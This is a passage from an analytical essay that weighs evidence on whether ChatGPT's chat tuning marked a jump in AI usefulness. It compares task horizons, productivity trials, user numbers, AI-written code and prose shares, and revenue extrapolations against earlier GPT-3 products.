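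That last step is the least reliable part of the series. METR's very short tasks take people up to 30 seconds, the longer ones start at a minute, and models do noticeably worse on the longer set. GPT-3.5's figure of 36 seconds falls between the two sets, so there are no tasks of that length to check it against.

ChatGPT isn't in the series. METR dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, when OpenAI released code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had withdrawn those models and the original GPT-3 by the time of the tests, so Kwa and colleagues used substitutes that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. The series shows that ability grew at a fairly ordinary rate across the period, but it can't show how dialogue training affected that ability.

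*Think Fast* (2026) estimates similar horizons for models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its estimates are 3 seconds for GPT-3, 17 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 53 seconds for GPT-4, so here the larger proportional increase comes before GPT-3.5 instead of after it. But GPT-3's horizon is at or below the shortest the method can detect (the text gives it as a twentieth of a second, but the table gives a twentieth of a minute), and the range for GPT-3.5 runs from under a second to 25 seconds. These errors are too large for either series to place a jump within a particular year.

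### Gain per use

The studies of support agents and programmers are the best evidence that GPT-3 products saved people time, but they can't be combined to show a trend, partly because they use different measures. The support study measured problems solved per hour, the 2022 Copilot trial measured minutes per task, and the field experiments measured pull requests per week.

Part of the difference between these results comes from the units. Someone who needs 55.8 per cent less time finishes $1/(1-0.558)\approx2.3$ times as many tasks in an hour, a gain of about 126 per cent. On the same scale, the small lab study of Copilot found a gain of about 12 per cent, which could have been chance. After conversion, the gains in rough order of date are 15 per cent for support agents in 2020 and 2021, 12 per cent for students using Copilot, 126 per cent for freelancers using Copilot in mid-2022, and 26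 per cent for company developers, mostly in 2023. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) also cites a 2025 randomized trial by Paradis and colleagues, in which developers with AI tools worked 21 per cent faster.

These numbers come from different tasks and different people, so they don't form a time series. If they did, AI would have become ten times as useful within months, shortly before ChatGPT, and then lost most of its value, which is implausible.

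The comparison group changed too, because from 2023 people without the tool could use ChatGPT. An experiment could then show a smaller difference between the groups even as AI became more useful to both.

Measuring a trend would require repeating the same experiment over time. Researchers could have hired a new group of freelancers every six months from 2021, asked them to write the toy web server from the 2022 trial, and given half of them the best model available at the time. Without repeated trials like these, the most direct measure can't show whether usefulness rose gradually or suddenly.

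### Users

AI Dungeon had between one and two million monthly players in late 2020 and early 2021. GitHub counted 1.2 million developers who tried Copilot's preview at least once in the year to June 2022. Replika's 10 million registered users aren't a fair comparison, since many joined before it used GPT-3.

Estimates of ChatGPT's users two months after launch ranged from 30 million to 100 million, the figure MIT Technology Review cited. The gap between these estimates is far larger than the audience of any GPT-3 product, and the lower estimate is 15 times the number of users AI Dungeon had in its best month.

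The biggest GPT-3 products had no more users in 2022 than in 2020, so the earlier figures hardly show a trend. On the generous assumption that the largest audience doubled every year, it would have grown from two million in late 2020 to eight million by the end of 2022. ChatGPT had four to twelve times that many users a few weeks later, which is well above any reasonable projection.

Much of the jump probably came from the price and the open web page, and the number of users is weak evidence of how many people found ChatGPT useful. The code and text that people produced are better evidence.

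### Code that models wrote

Daniotti and colleagues estimated how much new Python code on GitHub came from AI. They looked at functions, the self-contained blocks that make up a program, in public projects from 2019 to 2024. Few programmers label their AI-written code, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise it:

- They collected about 4,000 functions that people had written. Some came from 2018, before there were capable AI coding tools, and others from HumanEval and a related test set.
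- One language model described each function in English, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. Using two models kept the copy from following the original too closely.
- They trained GraphCodeBERT, an existing model for analysing code, to tell the two kinds apart.

On functions it hadn't seen, the classifier scored 0.96 on a standard measure. This means that, given one AI-written function and one human-written one, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96 times in 100.

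The classifier still flags some human code by mistake, and when AI writes very little, those mistakes could make up most of what it flags. The researchers therefore corrected the share it flagged:

$$\text{AI share}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier flags 10 per cent of human code and 90 per cent of AI code. If it flags 34 per cent of new functions, the AI share is $0.24/0.80$, or 30 per cent. If it flags 14 per cent, the share is 5 per cent. If human style has drifted and the true false-positive rate is 12 per cent, the first estimate falls only to 28 per cent, but the second falls by about half, to under 3 per cent. Estimates for the years before ChatGPT, which matter most for the trend, are therefore much more sensitive to such drift than later ones.

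With this correction, Daniotti and colleagues estimated that the AI share of American developers' functions rose from 0 per cent in 2020 to 30.1 per cent in December 2024. Their figure is 29 per cent in the version that *Science* published in January 2026 (Daniotti et al., 2026). *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an announcement from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, gives around 5 per cent for 2022. The papers show the quarterly values only in a graph, which rises abruptly three times, after Copilot's preview in 2021, after ChatGPT, and after GPT-4 and its rivals.

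The first of these rises counts against the claim that chat tuning caused the step change, because Copilot had no chat, but it is also the least certain. To check their method, the researchers tested it on data up to the end of 2021 and counted every detection of AI code as an error. That data includes the first six months of Copilot's preview. The 2021 rise can be real only if some of those detections were correct, which would mean the test data contained AI code.

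The classifier may also have missed much of Copilot's code. Its examples of AI code came from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and none came from Codex, the model behind Copilot at the time. Daniotti and colleagues also counted a function only if the programmer had changed more than 80 per cent of its lines. Copilot often finished a few lines inside a function that someone had started, in that person's own style, and the classifier could easily label the result as human-written. The true share in 2022 may therefore be above 5 per cent, which would make the later rise less steep.

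GitHub claimed that Copilot wrote nearly 40 per cent of the Python in files where developers had switched it on. Both that figure and the 5 per cent for all new Python code could be right if such files held an eighth of all new Python code.

From 2020 to 2022 the AI share grew by about 5 percentage points, and by the end of 2024 it had grown by another 25. This acceleration isn't enough to show a break, since new technologies commonly spread along an S-shaped curve that starts slowly and then steepens. If the share had been 1 per cent in mid-2021 and 5 per cent a year later, a standard S-curve through those two points would have passed 70 per cent by late 2024, far above the actual 30. We don't know the 2021 value well enough to rely on such a curve, but a rise to 30 per cent doesn't need a special cause. The three sudden rises in the graph, including ChatGPT's, are better evidence of jumps.

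Daniotti (2026) estimates that developers who went from using no AI to using it for 29 per cent of their code made only 3.6 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes to a project). Experienced developers made 6.2 per cent more, while those early in their careers, who used AI more, showed no measurable gain. The researchers think errors in their measure of AI use make these gains look too small, but the share of code AI wrote still clearly isn't a reliable measure of the time it saved.

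### Text that models wrote

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly estimates the AI share of ordinary prose from January 2022 to September 2024. It covers 687,241 complaints to an American financial regulator, 537,413 company press releases, 304 million LinkedIn job adverts and 15,919 United Nations press releases. The method estimates the share for a whole body of text, without classifying each document.

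| Kind of text | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% | 15.3% by August 2023, 17.7% by August 2024 |
| Company press releases (Newswire) | 2–3% | 24.3% in December 2023 |
| Job adverts by small firms | 0–2% | 6–10% in July 2023 |

Liang and colleagues treat the entire earlier level as false positives. The rate for UN press releases was still only 3.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2023, and reached 10.1 per cent two quarters later.

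This is the clearest break in any of the measures, and it appears in writing that people did for a practical reason, since most people who write to a regulator about their bank want their money back. Throughout 2022, when Jasper had tens of thousands of paying customers, AI left no visible trace in these kinds of writing. A small, constant amount of AI text could have been missed among the false positives, but a steady rise to a substantial amount would have been visible. Jasper's customers mostly wrote adverts and blog posts, where the trend before ChatGPT may have looked different.

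The use of language models surged in complaints and press releases three to four months after ChatGPT's launch, or later still for some press releases, and in job adverts after about five months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 by then, in March 2023, so the dates alone don't show whether the chatbot or the better model caused the surges. People may have needed a few months to think of using a chatbot for this kind of writing. Most of them were probably using the free version, which didn't include GPT-4, which makes the gradual spread of ChatGPT a more likely explanation.

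After the surge, growth nearly stopped. Liang and colleagues point out that new technologies normally spread gradually, not in a rush followed by a plateau. They suggest that everyone who wanted such a tool may have had one by late 2023, or that newer models' writing had become harder to detect.

### How far ahead of trend was the revenue?

Revenue allows a rough calculation of how large the jump was. One can extend the earlier growth and ask how many years early the money arrived:

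$$\text{years ahead}=\frac{\ln(\text{actual}/\text{trend})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor})}.$$

If revenue had been doubling every year and then came in at four times the expected amount, it would be two years ahead of trend, because a fourfold increase is two doublings.

At the end of 2021, Jasper and Copy.ai together had a run rate of about $44.5 million. In late 2022 they had about $82 million. By then Copilot had 400,000 subscribers, who at $10 a month would pay $48 million a year. The total of $130 million is an upper limit for these three products on the figures used here, since some Copilot subscribers may have been on free trials. (The slightly higher total of $140 million for the same products uses the highest reported figures for Jasper and Copy.ai.)

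The growth factor is $130/44.5\approx2.92$, so the trend for late 2023 is $130\times2.92$, or about $380 million. OpenAI's run rate had by then reached about $2 billion, which gives

$$\frac{\ln(2000/380)}{\ln 2.92}\approx1.5\text{ years}.$$

Techzine's *OpenAI reaches €1.45 billion annual revenue* reports a lower figure of $1.6 billion, which would make it 1.3 years.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figures:

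| Assumption | Growth factor | Trend for late 2023 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three products | 2.92 | $380 million | 1.5 |
| Jasper at its founder's lower figure for 2021 | 3.51 | $457 million | 1.2 |
| Only half of Copilot's subscribers paying | 2.38 | $252 million | 2.4 |
| Without Copilot | 1.84 | $151 million | 4.2 |

Copilot makes so much difference because it was free in 2021 and GitHub began charging for it in 2022. The charges added as much as $48 million to the 2022 total, more than half of the year's increase, without making the tool any more useful. Leaving Copilot out avoids that problem but excludes the GPT-3 product with the best evidence behind it.

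A growth rate calculated from two dates also can't show whether 2022 was an unusually good or bad year, or whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. Jasper's percentage growth had been slowing sharply, so a more realistic trend might fall below $380 million, which would make the jump larger.

The choice of companies probably also makes the jump look too small. We know the revenue of Jasper and Copy.ai because they succeeded and investors wrote about them. Companies that tried to sell GPT-3 products and failed left no such figures. Including them would probably lower the growth rate, which would put the true jump above 1.5 years.

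By contrast, GPT-4 makes the jump too large as a measure of chat tuning alone. By late 2023 OpenAI was selling GPT-4 to subscribers and developers, so part of the $2 billion was payment for a better base model. The comparison is also not exact, because the earlier totals are for companies that built products and the later one is for OpenAI alone. Adding Copilot's and Jasper's 2023 revenue to the later total would make the jump larger.

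### Comparison with sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts (2019) measures a jump much as the formula does, by converting it into years of progress at the old rate and subtracting the years that actually passed. Revenue made about 2.5 years of progress in one year, which again gives 1.5. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump moderate if it represents between 10 and 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it represents at least 100. Its *Discontinuous progress in history* reports ten events that clearly produced large jumps and five more that produced moderate ones.

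ChatGPT's revenue and number of users both fall well short of even the lower threshold. Its number of users was between two and four years ahead of a hypothetical trend of doubling every year.

Missing the threshold is weak evidence against a step change, because the threshold hardly works for something that grows this fast. At a growth factor of 2.92 a year, ten years of progress multiplies revenue about 45,000 times. OpenAI would have needed a run rate of $17 trillion by the end of 2023 to meet the threshold. Even on the slower trend without Copilot, it would have needed $68 billion. The thresholds make more sense for a technology that improves by a few per cent a year, where a decade's progress at once is large but possible.

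A more relevant point from AI Impacts is that many apparent jumps are ahead of the best-guess trend but shouldn't surprise anyone, because the earlier data left the trend so uncertain. Data from two dates and three products also leave the trend very uncertain. A result one to four years ahead of the trend is evidence of a real jump in revenue, but not of an unprecedented one.

### What OpenAI expected to earn

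OpenAI's revenue forecast is another measure. *Exclusive-ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) reported the forecast on 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. According to Reuters' *OpenAI on track to generate more than $1 billion revenue* (2023), OpenAI had projected $200 million for 2023 and had earned $28 million in 2022. Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI earned the $28 million before it charged anyone for ChatGPT.

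OpenAI was already forecasting that its revenue would grow about sevenfold in 2023 and fivefold in 2024, much faster than the trend in the products built on its models. It isn't clear how much of this growth OpenAI expected from ChatGPT, because the forecast became public only after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI also expected GPT-4 to be a great success, and forecasts that investors may see tend to be optimistic.

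OpenAI's revenue still exceeded the forecast. Reuters reported that by August 2023 the company was taking in more than $80 million a month, which is nearly $1 billion a year. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI expected $3.7 billion for 2024, compared with $1 billion in the forecast. Using OpenAI's expected growth factor of 5 for that year, the formula gives $\ln(3.7)/\ln(5)\approx0.8$, so revenue was about ten months ahead of plan. People who had followed only Jasper and Copilot had reason to be much more surprised than OpenAI's managers.

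Fortune also splits the $3.7 billion into $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from everything else. That $1 billion matched what OpenAI had once forecast for the whole company. But by 2024 the other businesses were also selling chat-tuned models, often to customers who had first heard of OpenAI through ChatGPT, so the $1 billion doesn't show what OpenAI would have earned without a chatbot.
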